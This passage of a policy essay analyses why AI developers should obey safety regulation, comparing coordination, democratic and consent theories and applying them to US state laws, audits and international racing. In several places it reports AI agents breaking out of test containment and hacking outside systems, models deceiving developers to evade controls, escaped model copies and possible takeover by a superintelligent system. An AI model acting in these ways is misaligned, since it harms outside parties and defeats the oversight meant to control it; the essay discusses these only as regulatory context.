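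A company that trains its models with 5 × 10^26 operations has to wait under either threshold, and it still has reason to wait as long as its main rivals do too. A company that uses 3 × 10^25 operations has to wait only under the lower threshold. If it has found a way to match the leaders with less computation, they will be watching what it does, and its waiting will help them to wait. If it makes translation software and none of the leaders would change their plans because of it, coordination gives it no reason to wait, though it may have other reasons to test its models.

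The lower threshold could also weaken the leaders' reason to comply. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a fine just above 4 was enough if inspectors caught half of all violations. Suppose they can catch half when the rule covers five developers, and the new threshold raises that number to 40 without adding inspectors. If the chance of catching a violation falls in proportion, to one in sixteen, the fine has to exceed 32. Lawmakers who change a rule therefore have to make sure that rivals will follow the new one as well as the old one, rather than assume it.

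Suppose the state replaces a duty to run containment tests with a ban on them. These tests check whether a model can break out of the closed computer system in which its developer runs it. Suppose also that a company has strong evidence that the tests prevent far more harm than they cause. If the company is right, the need for coordination no longer gives it a reason to obey, even if every rival obeys the ban.

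Matching other companies is valuable under the deadline but not under the ban on containment tests. A company's reports are more useful if they arrive when its rivals expect them, whereas its containment tests are no less useful when its rivals have stopped running theirs. The ban does put companies on an equal footing, since none spends time on tests that the others skip. But much the same happens in a race without rules, when all of them test less than they would like.

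Lawmakers could still have an honest reason for such a ban. After the break-ins during security tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, Congress might decide that the tests were too dangerous. If Congress were right, the ban could solve a coordination problem, because each company might want to run a risky test to keep up with the others even though all of them would be safer if nobody did. So whether coordination supports obeying the ban depends on whether the tests are too dangerous, which is what Congress and the company disagree about.

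### Authority from a fair vote

Democratic theories of authority start from this sort of disagreement. People have to live under one set of laws but disagree about what those laws should be, and nobody can get everything they want without someone else losing out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeremy Waldron and Thomas Christiano both think the right response is to give everyone an equal say. Waldron bases this on respect for other people's opinions, and Christiano on the equal importance of everyone's interests.

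Suppose Congress debates and passes the ban on containment tests, and a company secretly keeps testing. On the democratic view, the company has wronged its fellow citizens even if its tests are useful. They accepted that a vote would settle the matter, and the company gave its own opinion more weight than all of theirs. Companies have no vote, but the people who own and run them do, and they would be claiming a larger say than everyone else.

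This reason would apply equally to a law that required the tests, as long as Congress had decided in the same way. It doesn't depend on whether the ban solves anything or, unlike Raz's, on Congress knowing more about AI than the company does. Christiano thinks the majority's decision also replaces a citizen's own view of the merits when she decides whether to obey, so it provides what Raz calls a pre-emptive reason.

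Critics question why fairness in voting should take priority over other kinds of fairness. A company might think that the ban treats people near its data centres unjustly by exposing them to danger. Christiano answers that justice must be *seen* to be done. People will still disagree about whether the ban is just, but they can all see that everyone had a vote. He thinks people have a fundamental interest in being able to see that their society treats them as equals. Philosophers such as Richard Arneson and Steven Wall doubt that this interest matters so much. Their objection seems stronger when a bad law could kill people than when it only divides burdens unfairly, because the victims would gain very little from having had an equal vote.

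The theory also has limits. A vote has this authority only if the process was reasonably fair, including how people choose their representatives and run election campaigns. A company could fairly complain about a testing law if a rival had written it in secret and bribed enough members of Congress to pass it. A majority decision also lacks authority if it destroys the equality that gives the vote its authority, for example by taking the vote away from people who criticise AI companies.

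A more common problem for AI rules is that legislatures leave many of the details to officials. In the encyclopedia's version of the theory, the elected assembly has authority in its own right, while the executive and the courts have authority mainly because they carry out the assembly's decisions and keep them within limits. A company would have a democratic reason to meet a 10-day reporting deadline if Congress itself had voted for it. But if Congress voted only for "prompt" reporting and an agency chose the ten days, the company's reason would depend partly on whether the agency had done its job well. The government order in June that led Anthropic to switch off two models had even less connection to a vote, because Congress had not voted on those models.

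### When the company thinks the law is mistaken

A developer with good reason to think a law is mistaken can get three different answers about what to do. The table applies each answer to the changed rules, assuming that Congress passed each rule in a fair vote and that the developer would have kept the old version.

| New rule | Coordination | Democratic vote | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-day reporting deadline | Comply while rivals do | Comply | Comply if the company agreed to follow reporting rules |
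| Threshold of 10^25 operations | Comply if the company's pace affects others | Comply | Comply only if its agreement covers this |
| Ban on containment tests | No reason to comply if the company is right | Comply unless the danger is great enough to outweigh the vote | Comply only if its agreement covers this and the danger doesn't outweigh it |

The need to coordinate gives a company reason to follow a shared deadline even if it would prefer a different one, because an imperfect date that every company uses is better than a perfect one that only one company uses. But it is no reason to follow a useless or harmful rule, however many companies follow it.

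A company should still be slow to conclude that a rule is harmful. Suppose five developers each judge correctly nine times out of ten whether a rule does more harm than good, make their mistakes independently, and disobey when they think it does. If the rule is a good one, the chance that at least one developer will disobey is about 41%. That is a large risk where one fast developer can restart a race, even though each company's judgement is fairly reliable. This reason to obey still depends on results, and it gets weaker as the evidence against the rule gets stronger.

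If consent is the reason to obey, a company is bound only by what it agreed to. In the September accord at the White House, six companies agreed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. If signing the accord counts as a promise, a company that has since decided auditors are useless still has a reason to hire one. The accord does not mention a ban on containment tests, so it gives the company no reason to accept one.

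A company could also agree to something more general, for example by accepting a licence on the condition that it follow whatever safety rules the regulator makes. Such an agreement might cover the ban, though not every possible rule. John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher who based political authority on consent, thought that nobody could give a ruler the power to enslave or destroy them. The main weakness of the consent view is that it rarely applies, since most companies have never agreed to anything so broad and a new company may have agreed to nothing.

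Flanigan suggests that these theories can be combined. Each may identify a reason to obey, even if none establishes a general duty by itself, and together the reasons may be strong enough to settle what someone ought to do. If Congress voted for a 10-day deadline, a company's rivals are meeting it, and the company promised to report its incidents, then the company has three such reasons. Its belief that 15 days would be better is far too weak to outweigh them. A company that faces a harmful ban may have only the democratic reason to obey.

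A company can often avoid choosing between the law and safety. For example, a ban on containment tests does not require it to release an untested model. The company can obey the ban, keep the model switched off, publish the evidence it already has and ask Congress to change the law. This may cost it a lot of money, particularly if its rivals release their models, but losing money is a poor reason to disobey a law passed by a fair vote.

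The choice is harder if a copy of the company's model has already escaped onto other people's computers, and only a banned test on the original would reveal how to stop it. Most defenders of democratic authority allow that a strong enough reason can outweigh the duty to obey, and stopping the copy could well be such a reason. If it is, the company should run the test openly and tell the regulator what it is doing, so that the people it has overruled can judge whether it was right.

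## How much of a regulation's content coordination can settle

Even if AI developers need a common rule, that does not show how strict the rule should be, who should pay for it or whom it should protect.

Suppose several developers each have a model ready for release. Each model is expected to cause $100 million of harm to its own developer, through lawsuits and lost customers, and $400 million to other people. Each month of testing halves the remaining expected harm. A developer that waits alone loses $60 million a month, mostly to its rivals. If they all wait, each developer loses only $20 million a month from late sales, and its customers lose another $20 million a month because they get a useful product later.

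For a developer acting alone, the first month of testing would cost $60 million and save $50 million, so it releases immediately. A rule that applies to all developers makes waiting cheaper.

| Month of testing | Harm avoided for the developer | Harm avoided for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| First | $50 million | $250 million |
| Second | $25 million | $125 million |
| Third | $12.5 million | $62.5 million |
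| Fourth | $6.3 million | $31.3 million |

If the developers wrote the rule, they would require two months, because a third would cost each of them $20 million and save each only $12.5 million. Counting the costs and benefits to everyone, a third month is worth its $40 million cost, but a fourth is not. If the expected harm to other people were $2 billion instead of $400 million, the best rule would require five months, but the developers would still choose two because their coordination problem would be the same.

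### Rules that suit developers and harm everyone else

Two months of testing is too little in this example, but it still cuts the expected harm to the public from $400 million per model to $100 million. Developers could also agree on something that leaves the public worse off than the race did. Suppose a joint delay lets them keep selling their current models at high prices and put off buying chips, so that each gains $30 million for every month they wait. They would then want to delay for a year or more. Testing would achieve almost nothing in the later months, and customers would be paying for a delay that mainly protected the developers' income.

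A cartel like this has a real coordination problem, since each member would make more by releasing early while the others held back. Its members would welcome a state that punished anyone who did so. American airlines had something close to this between 1938 and 1978, when the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled their fares and routes and let no new company join the major airlines. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) lists airlines among the industries that the United States deregulated as criticism of such arrangements grew.

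AI developers could form a cartel without fixing prices. They might agree, for example, not to publish near misses, because when one company does, customers ask the others awkward questions. Each developer would consider itself better off, but the people living with the risk would know less about it.

### What the present laws require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training material. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer also has to test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

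California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). They must also report critical safety incidents and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. New York's RAISE Act now contains much of the same text.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
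|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Model duties enforceable since August | In force since January | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, in most cases | Developers that use more than 10^26 operations and have revenue above $500 million | The same as California |
| Incident reports | Without undue delay | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
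| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The need for coordination does help lawmakers set the penalties in the last row. Suppose a company would earn $30 million by ignoring a duty and inspectors would catch it half the time. The fine would then have to exceed $60 million to deter the company. Europe's maximum is about that high for a company with a turnover of $2 billion, and higher for larger ones. California's is far too low, unless prosecutors could count dozens of separate violations. So SB 53 might reassure companies that would be careful if their rivals were, but its fines alone would not stop a company that gains this much by cheating. A larger fine would make companies more likely to obey the rule, whether or not the rule was a good one.

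### Details that could have been different

Some provisions need a number, and several numbers would work. New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and California's 15-day deadline are both workable, although *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls New York's a marked departure from California's law. The choice depends on whether a legislature wants earlier warnings or fuller reports. The range of workable deadlines is much narrower in an emergency. California gives a developer 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

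A common deadline helps developers coordinate if they learn something from each other's reports, as in the earlier example of companies that use the same security software. California's reports, however, go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the public records law. From 2027 the office will publish anonymised, combined information once a year, which is too late and too vague to help a rival decide whether to release a model next week. The reports mainly help officials notice dangers, which would be useful even if developers were not racing each other.

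The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline. An analysis by the California Legislature lists an amendment that limited some kinds of incident to those that result in harm. Under the final text of SB 53, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face in July without any reported injuries, so that part of the definition would not have covered the attack. Another part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute whether that part applied to the attack.

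The computing threshold also needs a definite number. If a company can work out before training whether the rule covers it, its rivals often can too. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027. The department must consider how early and how easily companies can tell whether the law covers them, and whether outsiders can check. A threshold of 9 × 10^25 operations would serve these purposes as well as 10^26. Lowering it to Europe's 10^25 would bring in many more companies, and whether to do that depends on whom the law should burden.

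### Common standards that people disagree about

New York changed how its RAISE Act defines a large developer. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the original bill covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that legislators then adopted California's revenue test for the additional duties on large developers.

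The two tests give very different results for a rich newcomer. Suppose a company has raised $5 billion from investors, has no sales yet and spends $1 billion on computing to train a model as capable as the leaders' models. New York's original test would have covered it. California's law, SB 53, requires it to report incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but not to have a safety framework. SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so the company would not risk one if it failed to report incidents.

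The need for coordination is a reason to reject this exemption, because one fast newcomer can restart a race among companies that would otherwise wait. But it does not show that the newcomer should bear the same costs as established companies. A $5 million audit would take 1% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million, and 0.01% of the revenue of one that earns $50 billion. A state could apply the rules to newcomers and help them pay, as *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggested for smaller organisations under a licensing system. Taxpayers would then bear part of the cost, and whether they should is a question of fairness.

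Lawmakers also have to decide which harms count. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The risk that a model helps someone kill 40 people falls outside this definition, as do discrimination and job losses. The EU's AI Act has a wider aim that includes protecting fundamental rights, and developers could coordinate around either set of harms.

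Audits raise the hardest questions about a common standard. On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI audits. AB 1405, now law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026), creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity (CIO Dive). SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for recognising "independent verification organisations", which assess the risks of AI systems. It does not require anyone to hire one, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 goes further and provides for annual audits from 2028.

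The safety test in an earlier example caught 18 of the 20 dangerous models in a batch of 1,000 but also failed 98 safe ones. Suppose regulators have to choose between that strict test and a lenient one that catches 12 dangerous models and fails 10 safe ones. The strict test stops six more dangerous models and delays 88 more safe ones, so choosing it makes sense if one dangerous release is worse than about 15 needless delays. Engineers can estimate how often each test errs, but they have no special knowledge of how many delays are worth accepting to prevent one dangerous release. That number can't be determined from the companies' wish to follow the same standard.

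California has so far avoided choosing a single audit standard. Under SB 813, each organisation that applies for recognition proposes its own methods, so two companies could pass approved audits of quite different difficulty. That leaves room for better tests but also gives companies a reason to look for an easy auditor. The law forbids payments that depend on the result, but an auditor that keeps failing its clients may still lose them.

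An earlier version of the bill had private bodies certify models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would presume that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Under the final law, a court may consider an audit but need not treat it as conclusive. Either version could have given the industry a shared system of audits, but the first would have left more of the cost of accidents with the people injured, because it would have made their lawsuits harder to win.

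### Rules that a single developer would need

Some rules would be worth having even if only one company in the world could build frontier models and it had no competitors to race. The company could release a model that gave expert help with a biological weapon. Thieves could steal a model's weights and remove the safeguards. The company could also mislead the public about the danger or punish employees who reported it. SB 53 has provisions on all these subjects, and the EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to protect them from theft.

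The reason to require AI companies to guard their model weights is what a thief could do with them. If coordination were the only reason, companies that agreed to leave their weights unguarded would also have solved the problem. Competition can still strengthen the case for such rules, because a company may spend too little on security because its rivals do, and a shared minimum would help.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is already public in a similar form, but only if people can get it from a source other than a general-purpose AI model, such as a chemistry textbook. A rival's chatbot would not count, so developers have little room to argue, as they sometimes do, that their own restraint achieves nothing because a rival's model already gives the same dangerous help.

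Even so, the law does not directly ban releasing a model that helps with weapons. Each large developer defines its own danger thresholds and describes its own safeguards, and the state can fine it for breaking its own framework. The developer can weaken that framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The threat of fines makes promises more reliable, but companies in a race still have a reason to promise little, and those that promise less have fewer commitments they could be fined for breaking. The case for a rule on weapons depends least on coordination, so legislators could have set a stricter minimum without first deciding what sort of race the companies are in.

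### One national rule

A developer that sells its models in every American state could face fifty different deadlines, forms and lists of approved auditors. Supporters of a single national law say it would replace these with one set. Their argument has the same structure as the one for a common rule among developers. States would gain by using the same form, but each may prefer its own and wait for the others to switch.

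Some differences between state laws are easy for companies to handle. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours meets both New York's deadline and California's. Differences cause more trouble when one state requires what another forbids, or when safety staff have to write the same report in several ways. To limit duplicated work, SB 813 directs the state agency to accept, where practicable, audits that companies have already commissioned for similar requirements.

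States have also coordinated without Congress. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that New York's original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the amendments brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments cut New York's maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and made a similar cut for later violations, according to Morrison Foerster. California's bill had also once had a $10 million maximum, and the two states could have matched at that level if California had kept it. The wish for a common standard helps explain why they chose similar penalties, but not why they chose such low ones.

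People who want very different national AI laws make the same case for a national law, that companies should have one set of rules. In December 2025 the White House issued an executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome" national framework. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes the order as an attempt to limit state AI laws through federal lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules, and Amodei wants a federal power to block releases. All three proposals could make the rules the same in every state, but so could a federal law that banned state rules without replacing them.

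The argument also does not settle which government should write the single rule. SB 53 overrides new local rules about catastrophic risk from frontier developers, so California has used the case for uniformity against its own cities while resisting the federal government's use of it. State senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that California was taking the lead because the federal government was "unable or unwilling" to.

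California and New York both have a sensible way to reduce duplicate reporting. California may let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of its own, provided the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter. New York's regulator can also approve federal alternatives, according to Davis Polk. Under California's condition, a company could write one report without being held to a lower standard. That should be acceptable to anyone who wants national uniformity mainly to save paperwork, so those who reject it probably also want weaker rules, which need a separate argument.

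By early December 2026 Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law. The FRONTIER Act had been before the House since July, and panellists in Washington were debating whether federal law should override state law. The administration had meanwhile relied on the executive order, export controls on particular models and September's voluntary accord. On 3 December officials and the companies set dates for the accord. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so companies still have to follow SB 53 unless Congress or a court displaces it.

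### Mistakes that everyone makes together

Regulators usually know less about a new model than its developer does, and they may write a rule too early. Anderljung and colleagues warned in 2023 that premature rules could lock in bad requirements and burden the wrong companies. They wanted governments to invest first in standards and ways of testing models. They thought no model then on the market appeared dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety.

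In 2026, agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems during tests, so regulators no longer have to rely on predictions that this could happen. But the break-ins do not show which test would have prevented them, and a rule that required the testing methods of 2026 could be useless two years later.

Carvão and colleagues describe a problem with waiting for certainty. It is called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who wrote about the control of technology in 1980. Governments can change a new technology's course fairly easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people depend on it and changing it is expensive. According to Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, Collingridge thought it more promising to keep decisions flexible or reversible than to try to predict every harm. California's annual review of its definitions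 allows a little of this flexibility, though the department can only recommend changes.

Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, objects to making companies prove their products safe before selling them. He argues that such requirements prevent learning by trial and error, and cites historians who think regulation did this to nuclear power and advanced aviation. This objection is strong for most software, where a company can find a mistake and correct it the next day. It is weaker for a rule about publishing model weights, because nobody can recall published weights if something goes wrong. Thierer accepts that some uses of AI may need a more cautious approach, such as automated policing with facial recognition.

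A common rule can also spread one mistake to every company. Suppose five developers' models share a dangerous fault, and any single test has a 20% chance of missing it. If each developer uses a different test and the tests miss faults independently, the chance that all five tests miss it is about 0.03%. If a rule makes them all use the same test, the chance is 20%.

The strength of this case against a common test depends on whether a developer that finds the fault warns the others and they listen. If so, different tests are much safer. If each developer acts only on its own results, there is a 67% chance that at least one of the five misses the fault and releases a dangerous model, compared with 20% under a common test. So a common test is better when a single bad release is enough to cause a disaster and developers do not share what they find.

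Lawmakers could require the common test and a second one that each developer chooses for itself. The chance of at least one dangerous release would then fall to about 13%, and sharing the results would reduce it much further. Real tests would reduce the risk less, because testers read the same papers and tend to overlook the same things. The example still supports requiring a common minimum over a complete list of permitted methods.

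### Who shapes the rule

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation often serves the companies it regulates. As Carvão and colleagues summarise his reasoning, a few companies have a great deal at stake in a rule while each member of the public has very little. Suppose a rule costs 100 million users $3 a year each and earns five developers $60 million each. No user will spend a week fighting it, but each developer could spend $10 million on lobbyists and still gain $50 million. Even without bribes, officials may favour the companies because they depend on them for expertise or hope to work for them one day.

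The working groups that will advise California on SB 813 must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. The state has good reason to want these engineers, because they know how models fail. Since they work for competitors, they will probably object to a standard that favours one company, but they have much less reason to object to one that is too easy for all their companies or that keeps newcomers out.

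Anderljung and colleagues listed regulatory capture among the risks of their own proposals, along with lost innovation, a concentration of power in the licensed companies and abuse of the government's new powers. The group included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Their involvement illustrates how much the early debate about regulation relied on people from companies that the rules would cover, though it does not make the paper wrong.

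The clearest pattern in the state laws is that legislators weakened them before they took effect. California cut its maximum penalty by 90% and removed contractors from its whistleblower protections. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that earlier proposals would also have required outside audits and, for some systems, a "kill switch". These changes could reflect lobbying or honest doubts about what the state could enforce.

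There is less evidence that established companies have used these laws to keep newcomers out. *The Tragedy of AI Governance* suggests that the largest companies call for regulation partly because they hope to raise their competitors' costs. If so, SB 53 has done little to help them, because its $500 million revenue test exempts nearly every start-up from the heaviest duties. A licensing law would deserve more suspicion, since newcomers would need permission before they could compete.

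The fear of abuse looks more justified than it did in 2023, because the government issued an order against two of Anthropic's models in June. A law that lets officials stop a release should therefore specify what they have to prove and let the company appeal. Lost innovation is hard to judge, because SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and nobody can count the models that companies decided not to build.

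### Where the rest of the content has to come from

In the example of the developers and their tests, the best waiting period was three months if each model's expected harm to other people was $400 million, and five months if it was $2 billion. The developers would have chosen two months. The reason for a longer wait is that other people would bear most of the harm, and they have a claim to protection whether or not it suits the developers.

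Experts have to estimate how large the harm is and how quickly testing reduces it. Their estimates could easily differ by a factor of five, as the two figures in the example do. Better experiments might narrow the range, but they would not settle how to weigh a patient who waits longer for a new drug against a stranger who might die in an accident. Carvão and colleagues likewise think that policy analysis can never be neutral about values.

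People who will live under the rule and disagree about that trade-off have a claim to settle it by a fair vote. Suppose the legislature hears estimates that support anything from three months to five and chooses four. Some developers will still prefer three months, and some of their critics five. But once the law requires four, a developer that would have preferred three has a coordination-based reason to wait the extra month if its rivals are doing so too.

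## Regulation by one state when others are not bound

A developer required by law to wait can expect its domestic rivals to wait too, but not its foreign rivals, because the law does not cover them. If Congress makes American companies test their models for four months, a Chinese company can use those months to catch up, and no world authority can make both wait. Governments may then face the same problem the companies did, with each preferring strict rules everywhere but hesitating to impose them alone.

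### Three developers in two countries

Suppose there are three frontier developers, two in a country that is considering a testing rule and one abroad. The numbers in this example are all invented. A developer that goes fast has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and one that goes carefully has a 2% chance. A disaster at one developer does not change the chance of a disaster at another.

| Who goes carefully | Chance of at least one disaster |
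|---|---|
| Nobody | 27.1% |
| Only the two domestic developers | 13.6% |
| All three | 5.9% |

If all three developers go fast, the chance that at least one causes a disaster is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. The domestic rule halves that risk even though it does not bind the foreign developer. To cancel the gain, the foreign developer would have to respond recklessly enough to raise its own risk from 10% to more than 24%.

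The foreign government has less to gain by regulating first. If it made its one developer careful while the other two raced, the total would fall only to 20.6%. A country with most of the developers therefore has the most reason to regulate alone.

Now suppose that only the first developer to finish matters, because its system will either cause the disaster or put it so far ahead that the others no longer count. If everyone goes fast, the risk is 10% whoever wins. If a rule slows the two domestic developers and the foreign one wins, the risk is still 10%, and the country has lost the race. The rule works better if the domestic developers have a long lead. If one of them would still win half the time while going carefully, the risk falls to 6%.

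The assumption of independent risks fits accidents and thefts that can happen at any company well. For example, when agents broke out of tests at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, stopping one company's agents would have prevented its break-ins whatever the other company did. The swarm of hijacked machines that Amodei feared in September also fits, because any developer's agents could start one. The winner-takes-all assumption fits a system that could seize control for itself or give its owner a decisive military advantage.

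The benefit of regulating developers in one state can depend on what foreign developers do. A national ban on publishing a model that helps people make a virus is valuable until a foreign developer publishes an equally dangerous one, after which it achieves very little. Developers who use similar methods may also share a hidden flaw. If their failures always came together, the chance of at least one disaster would be 10% whether all three developers went fast or only the foreign one did.

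The objection that China will build the technology anyway is strong against a rule meant to prevent a takeover by the first superintelligent system, but weak against rules about containment, security and incident reports. The objection also affects whether a state may use force, because Wellman allowed force only when it secures a vital benefit, and a rule that leaves the risk at 10% does not secure one.

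### What a company can escape by moving

A domestic developer could also leave. If one of the two in the example moved abroad and went fast, the risk under the rule would be 20.6% instead of 13.6%. If both did, the rule would not reduce the risk.

Whether a company can escape a rule by moving abroad depends on what the rule covers. The EU's AI Act applies to developers that sell in Europe, wherever they are based, so a company that moved from Paris to Dubai would still have to comply to keep its European customers. But a rule about sales does not cover a model that a company trains abroad and uses only to build its next model, and some of the worst dangers may come from such internal use.

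Governments can make it harder for companies to move abroad. On 20 November 2026, President Trump said he would not let American companies build data centres outside the United States and announced penalties for those that tried, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He wanted the construction at home and wasn't trying to enforce safety rules, but a ban of this kind would also stop companies from avoiding such rules by building abroad.

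The United States can also slow foreign rivals. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes China as "probably many years behind" in chips (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Chinese models may be only months behind, though, so the controls have not given American developers years to spare. The controls may still lengthen the American lead a little, which makes it easier for American developers to be careful. They also give China a reason to suspect that American proposals for joint restraint are meant to keep it behind.

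Relocation therefore looks like a smaller problem than foreign competition, at least for the United States. A company has to move its staff and enormous amounts of equipment to escape a national rule, while competitors based abroad are not bound by it.

### Whether states have to race

Dasdan is as pessimistic about states as he is about companies. He draws on the security dilemma, in which one state arms to protect itself, its neighbours feel threatened and arm in response, and everyone ends up less safe. He compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on eight dimensions and finds AI in the worse position, partly because its civilian and military uses are hard to separate.

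Dasdan's main evidence is the war between Russia and Ukraine. While diplomats discussed limits on such weapons, both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. This shows how quickly states abandon restraint when they are fighting for survival, but the United States and China are at peace and trade with each other. He also lists low barriers to entry among AI's disadvantages. Barriers are low for copying an existing model but much higher at the frontier, where a data centre costs billions of dollars and needs chips that few companies can make.

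Thierer made a more practical version of the case in his 2023 study for the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. He doubted that rival powers would join a global pause or keep to it, and thought that trying to enforce one could cause conflict.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They argue that racing to build superintelligence is self-defeating if the first state to succeed will gain a decisive military advantage, which is the usual reason given for racing. A state that expects to lose has a motive to attack before its rival finishes. The winner may lose control of a system it built in a hurry. Even if it keeps control, whoever commands the system may become too powerful for a democracy to restrain. They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, also called an assurance problem.

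Whether they are right depends heavily on how dangerous the winner's system would be. Suppose a state values winning the race at 10, losing it at −10, a disaster at −100 and no race at 0. (These numbers are also invented, and for simplicity only the winner's system can cause a disaster.) If the risk of disaster is 10%, a state that races while its rival holds back is certain to win, but racing is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100, or −1, so it would do better to hold back too. If the rival races, holding back is worth −19, while racing with an even chance of winning is worth −10. Each state does best by matching the other, which makes this an assurance problem. If the risk is only 5%, racing against a rival that holds back is worth 4.5, and the states are in a prisoner's dilemma.

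The threshold is a risk of one in eleven. If two governments agreed about everything else, but one put the risk above that threshold and the other put it below, only one of them would be tempted to cheat on a treaty that the other was keeping.

Katzke and Futerman make a strong case to anyone who believes that superintelligence would be both decisive and very hard to control. Many people who want to win the race believe only that it would be decisive. Even if the risk is 10%, a state should not stop alone while its rival continues, so their argument supports seeking an agreement more than it supports a national pause.

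### A duty that does not depend on rivals

Some people want their own government to act first, even if other states are not bound. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called in November for an urgent pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. "SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.

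International law may require some action of this kind. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states already have a duty to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction. They base this duty on the human right to life, which requires states to take positive steps to protect people, and on the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law. Under that principle, a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse delaying preventive measures if the harm could be irreversible. They note that the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject, does not specifically address the risk of extinction.

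A duty like this need not depend on coordination. From the 1920s, fumes from a smelter at Trail in Canada damaged farms across the border in Washington State. An arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible and required controls on the smelter. A similar smelter in a third country would not have excused Canada. In the same way, a government that knows its developers may release something dangerous has a duty to the rest of the world to exercise some control over them.

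The argument from precaution has two weak points. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the exact legal meaning of the principle is still in dispute. The principle also deals with uncertainty about the danger, while the usual objection to national rules is about rivals. A government could accept that AI might kill everyone and still say that slowing its own developers would only let a more reckless country finish first. It could even describe its refusal to slow them as a precaution, since losing the lead might be irreversible too.

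This reply fails in the three-developer example with independent risks, because regulating alone halves the danger. If only the winner matters, the reply has some force, and the duty to protect life more plausibly requires a government to negotiate with its rivals than to stop its own companies. The duty may therefore exist in both cases but require different actions.

### An authority above states

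If companies need a state to coordinate them, the same reasoning seems to imply that states need a higher authority to coordinate them. Anyone who relies on the coordination argument has to accept this conclusion or explain why the argument applies to companies but not to states.

Hobbes wrote that kings face one another much as people without a government would, with weapons pointed and spies across the frontier. But he did not call for a ruler above the kings, because he thought that rulers who armed themselves also kept their subjects at work, which spared those subjects the misery of life without government. This reasoning applies poorly to AI if a careless developer in one country can harm people in every country.

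A better reason for a state to regulate only developers within its borders is that using force abroad is dangerous. A state can fine a company with little risk of violence. Suppose that in the example the two domestic developers are already careful, and the only way to make the foreign one careful is to threaten its government. If the threat worked, the risk of disaster would fall from 13.6% to 5.9%. But if the threat also had an independent 10% chance of starting a war as bad as the disaster, the total risk of either would be 15.3%. Milder pressure, such as limits on chips, avoids much of this danger, and states can already apply it without a world authority.

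A further obstacle is that a treaty binds only the states that join it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement on international institutions describes the consent of states as the traditional source of those institutions' authority. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. States could also stay out of an AI treaty, and those that did could attract developers who wanted to avoid its rules.

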